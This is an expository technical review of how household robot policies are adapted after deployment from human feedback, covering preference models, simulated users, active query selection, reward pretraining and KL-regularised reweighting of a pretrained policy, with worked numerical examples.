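# Adapting Robot Policies with Human Feedback After Deployment: What the Feedback Can and Cannot Specify

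## Robots that learn from people after training

Deployment-time adaptation means changing a robot's behaviour after training, in the place where people use it. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) describes a household robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where every mug was ceramic or metal. Its buyer owns a glass mug, and when she asks for it, the robot crashes. She cannot rewrite the control program, and retraining would require someone to define numerically what counts as fetching a mug well. But she can show the robot how to pick up the glass mug, take over the controls, say which of two attempts was better, or tell it that the material doesn't matter.

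Robots of this kind have begun to reach homes. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that GigaAI had a first batch of 100 humanoids in household testing by June 2026. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes a San Francisco company that sells house cleaning by humanoid robots, and writes that earlier automation struggled in cluttered, unpredictable homes.

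Robots don't always need to adapt to an unfamiliar room, though. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026), a general-purpose vision-language model directed a humanoid using a library of ready-made skills. The robot tidied a new kitchen without any training data from it, although the user still had to say where the coffee bags should go.

### Changed surroundings and changed wishes

A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, written as a function π from states to actions. The base policy is the pretrained policy as delivered, before anyone has adapted it to a user or a site. A reward function R assigns a numerical score to each state and action, and the robot is meant to behave so that the total score is as high as possible. Nobody has written down the buyer's reward function. It is a convenient fiction for what she wants, and most methods for learning from her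 are attempts to estimate it.

A robot may need to adapt after deployment for two reasons, even when nothing is wrong with its base policy. Peng and colleagues call it a state shift when the surroundings have changed, for example through new objects, new lighting or a cat on the floor, and a reward shift when the surroundings are fine but the user wants something else. Their example of a reward shift is a robot that learned "get the fruit" only from apples, but whose user would be happy with any fruit. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) gives a similar pair of examples from outdoor navigation, in which a policy proposes a route that the particular robot cannot cross, or one across residential lawns that the operator of a delivery robot would rather avoid.

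When the robot drops the glass mug, it may have lacked the skill to hold it or misunderstood what its owner wanted. If she treats all her mugs alike, the robot needs to learn to handle a new material. If she thinks of the glass one as a cup, fetching it would have been wrong even with a perfect grip. The crash looks the same in both cases, but the distinction matters because an engineer or a sensor can confirm that the robot's grip has been fixed, while only the owner can say what she meant by "mug". *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, points out that a humanoid applies physical force, so a wrongly learned preference can also become a safety problem.

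### How a policy turns noise into movement

Many current policies are generative, meaning they sample one movement from a range of possible ones, much as an image generator produces one of many possible images. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) brought this approach to robot control. These policies output action chunks, which are short sequences of actions generated together, such as the arm positions for the next ten time steps.

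To produce a movement, the program starts with random numbers, one for each quantity at each time step. A neural network takes these numbers and the robot's current state and estimates how much of the numbers is noise. The program removes a little of that noise and repeats the process until it has a usable movement. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) describes how engineers train the network by adding known amounts of noise to recorded movements and adjusting the network until it predicts what they added.

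Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. *π0* (2024) uses it in a policy that takes in camera images, a written command and the robot's joint angles. During training, the network learns which direction to move along a straight line from random noise to a recorded chunk of movement. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the point a fraction τ of the way along this line as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where A is the recorded chunk and ε is the noise. For example, if a joint angle is −0.8 in the noise and 0.4 in the recording, it is −0.2 at the halfway point, and ten equal steps of 0.12 cover the whole distance.

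The randomness is useful because it lets a generative policy reproduce different modes (distinct ways of carrying out the same task). For example, the recordings may show some people reaching round a vase on the left and others on the right. A network that must give one best answer tends to average the two and hit the vase. A generative policy can keep both modes, and the random start determines which one it produces. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that in a flow-matching policy, the starting noise fully determines the chunk when the inputs and settings are held fixed. So a person who dislikes one attempt may well like the next from the same policy.

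### Once round the loop

In each cycle of adaptation, the robot acts, a person responds, software converts the response into a training signal, the policy changes, and someone checks the result. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this cycle on a real robot arm that picks up a red cube and places it on a plate. They wanted the arm to carry the cube higher so that it could clear an obstacle.

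In each round, the arm made 50 attempts. The preferred attempts became training examples with an extra marker before the written instruction. Successful attempts of every kind, accumulated over the rounds, became examples without the marker. After training on both, the same network could produce a "preferred" movement or an "ordinary" one. The program exaggerated the difference between the two, so that new movements went further than the examples. After three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, the cube's maximum height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 cm.

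The check has to cover the underlying task as well as what the person asked for. In most of the simulated trials of the same method, success at that task stayed above 90 per cent early on, but more aggressive steering lowered it by 20 to 30 percentage points. The "preferences" in these tests were also easy to measure. In simulation, software ranked the attempts by a quantity such as the greatest height of a bowl, and on the real arm the goals were again height, speed and throwing distance. Most of what an owner wants from a robot in her kitchen is harder to measure.

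Other versions of the loop differ mainly in what the person does and which part of the system changes. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) have an operator watch the robot work and take over when it goes wrong, while a second process retrains the policy on the accumulated data for the next round. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* leaves the base policy frozen and changes only the sampling, the stage that turns noise into movement. This avoids the data and computing needed to retrain the policy at every new site.

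### What a person asserts

The person's response can take several forms. Describing each one literally helps, because the software usually infers more from a response than the person expressed.

- Comparison. Someone who watches two behaviours and picks A asserts that A is better than B. She has not said that A is good, or why she chose it, or by how much it wins. A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of such methods, gives this as their main drawback: the answers are easy to give, but it can take a great many of them. Letting people answer "about the same", or say how strongly they prefer one option, gets somewhat more out of each question.
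- Takeover. Someone who seizes the controls asserts that, at this moment, she would rather steer than let the robot carry on. Liu and colleagues go further and treat the robot's steps just before a takeover as poor ones. Bıyık also counts the absence of a takeover as mild approval, on condition that the person was there and able to step in.
- Demonstration. Someone who shows the task asserts that this is an acceptable way to do it. If she carries the coffee round the far side of the table, she may be protecting the laptop, or avoiding the table's edge, or just taking her usual path.
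- Remark. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names an object and hints at a reason, which a demonstration cannot do. It does not say how wide a berth to give the laptop, or whether a phone counts too. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has a language model turn such a remark into edits to the list of features that the reward function scores: add the laptop, widen it to all electronics, strike out a bowl that no longer matters. The method takes from the words only *which* features count. How much each one counts it estimates from demonstrations.
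- Marking what is irrelevant. Someone who says that the mug's material doesn't matter asserts that two situations call for the same behaviour. Peng and colleagues build their method on this kind of answer, and use it to stretch one demonstration over many variations of the scene.

### From answers to scores

Turning comparisons into a reward function requires an assumption about how scores produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards along clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The chance that the person prefers A is then

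$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the robot carries the mug slowly and upright in clip A, which totals 3 points, and hurries in clip B, which totals 2. For this difference of 1, the model gives a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose A. The chance would be 95 per cent with a difference of 3, and 50 per cent with equal totals. Under this model, people sometimes contradict their own standard, mostly when the totals are close.

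To learn, the software uses the formula in reverse, starting from the known answers and searching for the scores that make them most probable. For example, there might be only two candidate reward functions, equally likely at the start. One scores the slow clip a point higher than the hurried clip, and the other scores it a point lower. After one vote for the slow clip, the first candidate is 73 per cent likely to be correct. A second independent vote of the same kind, on a similar pair, raises that to 88 per cent, and a third raises it to 95. If the second vote had gone the other way, it would have cancelled the first and returned the odds to fifty-fifty.

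How quickly this happens depends on how reliable the software assumes the person is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the scores by a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0, the model treats the person's answers as random, and as β grows without limit, it assumes the person always picks the higher total. Nobody knows the right β for the owner of the glass mug, but with β = 2 instead of 1, that first vote would have moved the odds to 88 against 12.

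### Simulated users

Most published results on learning from comparisons come from simulated users, programs that answer from a known reward function, sometimes with errors added. Lee and colleagues explain that testing every candidate algorithm on people would be too slow, and that a real person's reward function is not available to check the outcome against. Their perfect simulated teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward. They then change it in one way at a time: it answers at random according to the formula above, flips one answer in ten, gives more weight to the end of a clip, skips pairs in which neither clip is good, or declares near-ties equal. They do not claim that any of these is an exact model of a person.

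*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still takes its error types from this scheme. A newer kind of simulated user is a language model playing a person. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answers from a written profile of preferences and is instructed not to invent others. It converses more naturally than a formula does, but the correct answers are still fixed in advance, and a real user may never have formed many of the preferences in the profile.

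Query counts measured with such a program therefore don't carry over to people, partly because answering takes people so much time. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, allow their scripted teacher 5,000 comparisons for a simulated button-pressing task and 10,000 for a sweeping task. At ten seconds a comparison, 5,000 would take one person nearly fourteen hours. For a window-opening task with human volunteers, they used 400 answers from five people.

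The more serious problem is that people may be judging clips by something other than the true reward. The volunteers' screen showed each clip's true total reward above the animation, as a reference for doubtful cases. Yet when the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers chose the one with the lower total. A program that answers from the true reward with occasional mistakes will not reproduce this pattern, because the volunteers' choices were not mistakes.

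The difference between scripted and human answers seems to matter much more on some tasks than on others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one method under both kinds of answers on a set of simulated tasks. The average score falls only slightly, from 78.6 with scripted answers to 75.5 with human ones. On one walking dataset it drops from 108.1 to 90.8, while on a hopping dataset the human answers do slightly better. Simulated results are a reasonable guide to which method to try, but a poor basis for promising a robot's owner that fifty answers will be enough.

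Anyone who wants to rely on this kind of adaptation needs to know how few answers are enough, since each one takes a person's time and gives the robot little information. They also need to know how much error those answers can contain before they make the policy worse, and how much people's preferences differ from the reward, since people who could see the score still chose lower-scoring behavior.

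## Choosing which questions to ask

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so a robot needs a minimum number of answers even if its owner never makes a mistake. Suppose the robot could do a job in N different ways and the owner wants exactly one of them. A series of k answers has 2^k possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2^k candidates. The robot therefore needs at least log₂ N answers, which is 3 for 8 candidates, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. Mistakes raise the number, and pretraining lowers it by ruling out candidates before the first question.

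The software reaches this minimum only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half, and ordinary comparisons often don't. If the 1,000 candidates have nothing in common, each answer eliminates only the losing behaviour, so finding the favourite takes 999 comparisons. To get close to ten, the software has to use each answer to draw conclusions about behaviours the owner hasn't seen.

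The software can do this if it assumes she makes a consistent trade-off. Suppose she will accept a slower path if it keeps the robot further from her cabinet, at some fixed rate between 0 and 1.6 seconds per centimetre. The software shows her two paths, one of which takes 4 seconds longer and leaves 5 cm more clearance. If she prefers the slower path, 5 cm is worth at least 4 seconds to her, so her rate is at least 0.8, which rules out the lower half of the range. If her true rate is 1.13, the next four questions might run as follows.

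| Extra seconds for 5 cm more clearance | Does she prefer the slower path? | Her rate lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0.8 and 1.6 |
| 6 | no | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| 5 | yes | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| 5.5 | yes | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| 5.75 | no | 1.1 and 1.15 |

Five answers narrow the range from 1.6 to 0.05, but they get harder to give. In every question, she would accept up to 5.65 extra seconds for the extra clearance. In the first question the clearance adds 4 seconds, so the choice is easy. In the last it adds 5.75, only a tenth of a second more than she would accept, and hardly anyone could reliably notice so tiny a difference in preference between two paths on a screen.

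### Cutting the space of weights

Most jobs involve more than two considerations, so researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features. For a behaviour ξ, the list Φ(ξ) might contain its duration, its clearance and how upright the mug stays. The reward is w·Φ(ξ), where w holds one weight per feature. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) explains that if a person prefers A to B, then w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. If each possible set of weights is a point in space, this answer places the true weights on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Doubling all the weights changes none of the answers, so only their proportions matter, which is why a single number, seconds per centimetre, was enough for the cabinet.

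Because people make mistakes, the software uses the Bradley–Terry model to lower the probability of weights that are inconsistent with an answer, instead of discarding them. It represents the resulting probability distribution with a sample of weight vectors, often about a thousand, and scores possible questions against this sample. Planning the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so the usual method picks the best next question, waits for the answer, updates the sample and repeats.

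### Questions that people can answer

An early scoring rule, volume removal, looks for the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. For a question Q it amounts to maximising

$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

where P(q) is the chance of answer q, averaged over the sampled weights. With two possible answers, V is highest, at ½, when each answer is equally likely. This is the halving rule again, but it has an odd flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the same behaviour twice also achieves the maximum. The person would have to toss a coin, so both answers have a probability of ½, and the rule gives a perfect score to a question that teaches the robot nothing. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice because the search got stuck on other, less "optimal" questions.

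Pairs that are nearly identical cause the same problem. In one example, a robot needs to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

Information gain fixes this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

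$$I(Q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)]$$

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure of her answer even though she knows what she wants. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to give.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much this matters. Suppose half the sampled weights favour clip A and half favour clip B, so the first term is one bit. If the clips' totals differ by 3 points under every set of weights, the answer provides about 0.72 bits of information. A 1-point difference provides 0.16 bits, and a 0.2-point difference only 0.007, so it would take about a hundred of those near-ties to match one clear choice. Volume removal gives all three questions the same score.

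Often an easier question would divide the possible preferences at the same point. If the person's dislike of a speed grows with its distance from her favourite, then 3 against 7 metres per second divides the range at the same point as 4.9 against 5.1. In the cabinet example, the last question could offer 50 cm for 57.5 seconds, if the room allows it, which makes the difference ten times larger. The model then predicts a more reliable answer. Whether people really notice one second in a minute more easily than a tenth of a second in six is a separate question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

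Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four simulated settings tested: an abstract control system, a driving task, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (an arm on a mobile base) reaching past obstacles. The tests used 100 randomly generated reward functions and simulated answers. Adding an "about equal" option helped both methods and reduced wrong answers.

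They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method and presented in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task, while volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. They judged by their own preferences, having first ranked the features to help them stay consistent. The study doesn't show how well 15 random questions would have worked. A later paper, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), describes information gain as the standard choice.

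### Asking in batches

Choosing each question after the previous answer can keep people waiting. When Bıyık and Sadigh used volume removal to build new behaviours for each question, computation took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. They cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds per question by choosing ten questions at once from a prepared set. If several people want the same thing, they can also answer different parts of a batch at the same time.

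The ten best questions, scored one by one, are likely to be ten versions of the same question. A batch has to be varied as well as informative. One of their methods, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one and repeats this until ten remain. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a more formal tool, the determinantal point process, which gives a high probability to sets of dissimilar items. For two questions with information scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the value of the pair is proportional to

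$$q_1 q_2 (1 - s^2)$$

apart from an exponent on the scores that sets their importance relative to variety. Two questions worth 0.9 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, get about 0.08. Two worth only 0.6 bits, with a similarity of 0.2, get about 0.35 and win easily. Two copies of the best possible question get zero.

In tests with 100 simulated users per task and 60 to 90 error-free answers each, this method did best in four of five tasks, and successive elimination did best in the fifth. With any batch, however, the first answer can't improve the second question. The theoretical guarantee for the 2018 method reflects this limit, since in the worst case batches of ten could require ten times as many answers as asking one question at a time.

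The human study in this work was larger than most, with ten people answering 150 questions for the driving task and 150 for the tossing task. The researchers judged that the learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 answers, and that the tossing had settled after about 100. In the tossing task, people could choose which basket to aim for, and their learned rewards fell into four groups. Some who wanted the far basket accepted the near one as second best, while others preferred a long throw that missed both, since it was at least aimed at the far one. In the driving task, one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The researchers had no true reward function to compare these results with, so they judged the figures of 70 and 100 by eye. Both figures are also for rewards with just four features, which the researchers chose by hand.

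### Six answers, or ten

More recent studies with real users need far fewer questions, partly because the questions are better designed. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts with several very different sets of weights that still fit the answers so far. For each set, it computes the path that would be best if those weights were correct, then asks about the most informative pair of paths. It also alters the imagined surroundings, for example by moving objects on a table or changing a road from grass to gravel, because the real scene may never require a choice between the two things the robot needs to compare.

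With simulated users, CRED passed 95 per cent accuracy after 4 questions in a spacecraft-landing game and after 10 in a task of carrying coffee across a table. In street navigation, accuracy levelled off after around 16 questions and ended at about 91 per cent. In the human study, 25 people answered six questions per task. With CRED, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for navigation. A method that drew random paths in random surroundings reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. The random method had been competitive at navigation in simulation, but people found its paths harder to compare, rating the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7, against 6 for CRED.

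A robot can also ask fewer questions by skipping what it has already learned. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. Software that treats all parts of the demonstration as equally reliable may become confident in a false conclusion about how much distance to the person matters, and then use its first few questions to correct the mistake. The paper's method sorts the features into three groups before asking anything. It keeps what the demonstrations taught about the laptop, starts from scratch on the distance to people, and assumes that an irrelevant apple on the table has a weight close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then leads the robot to ask about people without further instruction, because that is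 where it is uncertain.

In simulation, this improved the average result by 13 per cent after five questions and by 11 per cent after ten. If the software misjudged which features the person had neglected, it discarded correct information and started at a disadvantage. In the human study, 12 people each answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under four conditions. In some conditions, they were also told which feature the robot was uncertain about and asked to concentrate on it. Both the better starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers supplied the correct grouping of features in every condition, so the study didn't test whether the software could identify the neglected features itself.

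The explanations made answering easier, but not everyone liked them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. Simulations supported their concerns. With one neglected feature, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about only the distance to people contain no information about how to weigh it against the laptop.

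In both 2026 studies, the researchers assigned people preferences, such as avoiding the electronics, keeping the mug upright or staying off asphalt. This lets them measure accuracy, but someone following a short instruction probably gives more consistent answers than someone working out how she wants a robot to carry her coffee. Six to ten answers are enough to recover a few assigned weights when the software already has the right features. In the only study here where people answered long enough to settle on their own preferences, they needed 70 to 100 answers. That study used older methods, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from better questions.

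### When the reward is a neural network

All these methods benefit from treating the reward as a weighted sum of features. With four features, the same four weights determine the reward everywhere, so an answer about one corner of the kitchen changes the predicted reward in every other corner. A neural network that computes rewards directly from states and actions has no such small set of weights, and an answer about one kind of movement may do little to improve its predictions about another.

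When the reward model is a neural network, a common substitute for information gain is disagreement. The software trains several reward networks from different random starting points and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that this method often did only slightly better than picking pairs at random in earlier experiments. They attribute this to questions about behaviour that the policy no longer produces. A robot learning to grasp blocks gains little from an answer about something it tried an hour ago and won't do again, even if that answer makes the reward network more accurate overall.

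Their simplest demonstration is a simulated agent crossing a square from one corner to the other, with eight comparisons in total. The pairs with the greatest disagreement mostly came from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. Drawing random pairs from the most recent attempts gave better results. They support this with a bound. If the learned reward is off by at most ε on average in the situations the current policy encounters, then the resulting error in the policy's estimated value is at most

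$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards and α is the error from estimating long-run value. Mistakes about places the policy never visits don't appear in the formula.

The full method combines recent questions with two changes to training. On a simulated walking task with 100 comparisons, it scored 803, against 389 for the standard method with disagreement-based questions and 949 for training on the true reward. In a separate test, changing only the choice of questions also greatly improved the results. The gains were less clear elsewhere. With 2,000 comparisons, success at unlocking a door rose from 74 to 80 per cent, but results varied by almost 40 points between runs. All the answers came from a program that never made mistakes, and the number of answers ranged from 60 to 10,000, far more than a household would tolerate.

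Asking only about recent behaviour could keep the software from discovering that a quite different way of carrying the mug would be better. The bound concerns how well the software can evaluate its current policy, but finding a better alternative also requires a reasonable estimate of the reward for that alternative. When Hu and colleagues took 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole history, performance fell, so in their tasks local questions were the better use of a limited number of answers. However, their policies were still learning to walk. A pretrained robot that can already do the job in several ways has more to lose if the software never asks about the ones it isn't using.

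### Differences that never change behaviour

Even with a weighted sum, the robot may not need to know the weights precisely. Suppose there are only two routes past the cabinet, and one is 3 seconds slower but leaves 10 cm more clearance. The slower route is better if the owner's rate is above 0.3 seconds per centimetre. The robot can find out which route is better by asking her to choose between them, so the five questions that narrowed her rate to 0.05 would have been mostly unnecessary.

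Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a scoring rule. (An acquisition function is any rule for scoring possible questions.) The designer first chooses a measure f(w, w′) of how similarly two reward functions behave, for example whether they rank a set of movements in the same order. The software then selects the question that maximises

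$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(w,w')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(q \mid w)\right]}$$

For each possible answer, the numerator measures the similarity between pairs of candidate rewards, counting a pair more heavily when both rewards make that answer likely. The best question therefore leaves candidates that lead to similar behavior, even if their weights differ. Information gain is a special case in which f favors certainty about the weights.

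With maximum regret, an earlier alternative, the software finds two plausible rewards where the best behaviour for each scores badly under the other, and the person chooses between those two behaviours. This method also ignores harmless differences, but the software must work out the best behaviour for any candidate reward, which can be slow.

Ellis and colleagues tested their rule for choosing questions when the robot in use differs from the one shown in the questions. In a simulated feeding task, the comparisons showed one make of robot arm, and the learned reward had to work on another. Their rule did better than information gain on this task and on an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. The answers were simulated, and about 95 per cent of them were consistent with the true reward.

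The robot can ask fewer questions this way only if it is known where the robot will work. If the owner buys a wider cabinet and the two routes change, a distinction that made no difference last week may now determine which route the robot should take, and the robot has never asked about that distinction.

### When to ask

A question also has to be worth the interruption. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for even the best question. They argue that stopping then is optimal because later questions should bring diminishing returns. Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, later noted that common rules for scoring questions lack the form of diminishing returns that would guarantee good results when each question depends on earlier answers. In practice, someone also has to decide how many bits of information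 ten seconds of the owner's time are worth.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which the robot asks for help when its performance gets noticeably worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only if it has questions left in its budget and has waited long enough since its last request. A simulated expert then provides a corrective action, which contains more information than a comparison.

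Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on a simulated arm learning to pick up a cube. Without help, the arm succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Asking at every opportunity raised success to 100 per cent and used 26.6 per cent of the nominal budget. SPARQ also reached 100 per cent, using 13.2 per cent of the budget. But asking at random moments reached 100 per cent too, using 12.6 per cent, and scored slightly higher than SPARQ once the penalty for asking was subtracted. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being easy, so that help is useful at almost any time, and say that SPARQ learned faster and spread its requests more evenly. The experiment is good evidence for asking less often, but only weak evidence for using progress to decide when to ask.

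## What the pretrained policy contributes

With CRED, a robot needed only six answers to learn how someone wanted it to carry coffee. Simulated robots that learned to walk or unlock doors from neural-network rewards used 60 to 10,000. Much of this gap comes from how far earlier work had narrowed the choice before the first question. In CRED, researchers narrowed it by hand when they chose the features. Pretraining can narrow it by teaching the robot which movements accomplish a task, so that its owner only has to choose among them. It can also teach the reward model what many tasks have in common, so that a few answers are enough to identify a new task.

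### Starting from nothing

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aims to reduce the number of answers needed by robots that start without either kind of knowledge. The simulated robot first explores without feedback, trying to reach as many different states as it can, so that its later clips differ from one another. A program then compares clips, a reward network learns from the answers, and the robot practises to raise its score. Whenever the reward network changes, the software rescores all the robot's past movements, so the robot can keep learning from them.

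*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that learning to open a drawer this way takes 25,000 simulated answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would spend almost 70 hours watching clips to give that many.

PEBBLE is also the best counterexample to the idea that a robot needs pretraining to learn from few answers. Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves and taught a simulated cart to swing a pole and a one-legged hopper to do a backflip, with 50 answers each. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg with 200. None of these tasks took more than an hour of human time. But they judged the results by eye, and any recognisable backflip counted as a success. A backflip is also visible in a one-second clip, whereas a robot opening a drawer has to reach the handle, grip it and then pull, so a person can't compare two ways of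 pulling until the robot has learned to grip.

### Pretraining the reward

Hejna and Sadigh gave the robot a head start by pretraining its reward model on ten other tasks. For each task they made 25 variations, with objects and goals in different places, and a program compared 6,000 pairs of clips per variation using the known reward. They then looked for starting weights ψ that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

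where L_i measures how badly the model predicts the answers for task i. The expression in the large brackets is the model after one small step of learning on that task, with α setting the size of the step. The search therefore favours weights that do well after a little adjustment, even if they do badly before it. This technique is called model-agnostic meta-learning.

While the robot practises a new task, a person answers a batch of 8 to 20 questions every few thousand steps, mostly about pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree. After each batch, the software resets the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the previously adapted weights.

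For six new tasks, Hejna and Sadigh cut PEBBLE's largest budgets by a factor of 20, to between 200 and 2,500 simulated answers, including 1,000 for the drawer task. In five of the six, the robot still did as well as one trained on the true reward. But pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, so the method moves most of the answering to an earlier stage. This would suit a manufacturer, since a program can give the early answers and every buyer benefits. The method only works if the buyer's task resembles the earlier ones, and Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to be better for a very different task.

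They tested feedback from real people separately, also in simulation. One expert, who knew the method and the tasks, answered 36 questions about moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 about reaching with a jointed arm, 64 about closing a window and 100 about closing a door. When the reward models disagreed most about a question, its clips often looked identical to a person, so users could skip questions, and half of those about the window and door were chosen at random. With the same number of questions, PEBBLE made no progress on the window. It made progress on the door, probably because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which steered it away from a solution that worked.

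Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, each answered 48 questions about reaching. The pretrained reward beat PEBBLE for every user, but results began to decline when a user's answers matched the true reward less than 75 per cent of the time.

Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies trained on simulated answers to a real Franka arm. It missed its target by about 6 cm when reaching, and by 19 or 6 cm when pushing a block, depending on the goal. These errors were smaller than PEBBLE's but larger, on average, than the researchers' limits for success, which were 2.5 and 5 cm.

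### Reweighting the base policy

In these experiments the robot still had to learn every movement by practice. A household robot's base policy can already do many jobs in several ways, so adapting it can mean changing how often it uses each method.

If the software only maximised the learned score, it could abandon everything the base policy does well for whatever the score, with all its errors, happens to rate highest. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀. For a behaviour ξ with score R(ξ), the software looks for the policy π that maximises

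$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[R(\xi)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(\xi)}{\pi_0(\xi)}\right]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy, and is unrelated to the rationality constant with the same letter.

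The solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive for language models. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(\xi)}{\pi_0(\xi)\, e^{R(\xi)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z be its actual total, and divide by it:

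$$\pi^*(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{R(\xi)/\beta}$$

The objective is then β ln Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The best adapted policy is therefore π*, the base policy with each behaviour's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled. This has the same form as the earlier voting example, with the base policy in place of the starting odds.

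Suppose the robot can pass a vase on the left or the right. Adaptation multiplies the odds of going left by exp(d/β), where d is the score for going left minus the score for going right. If the base policy goes left 20 per cent of the time, the odds are 1 to 4. Reaching 88 per cent requires odds of about 7.3 to 1, or about 29 times the original odds. The natural logarithm of 29 is about 3.4, so going left needs a score advantage of about 3.4β. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities, along with the chance that someone watching 50 attempts will see the behaviour at least once.

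| Share of the base policy's attempts | Score advantage needed to reach 88% | Chance of appearing in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0β | almost certain |
| 20% | 3.4β | almost certain |
| 1% | 6.6β | 39% |
| 0.1% | 8.9β | 5% |
| 0 | impossible | 0 |

A behaviour with zero probability under the pretrained policy stays at zero, whatever its score. Feedback can in principle make a rare behaviour more likely, and one that is ten times rarer needs a score only about 2.3β higher. The harder problem is that the owner can't prefer a behaviour she never sees, and she has to watch about ten times as many attempts before the rarer one turns up.

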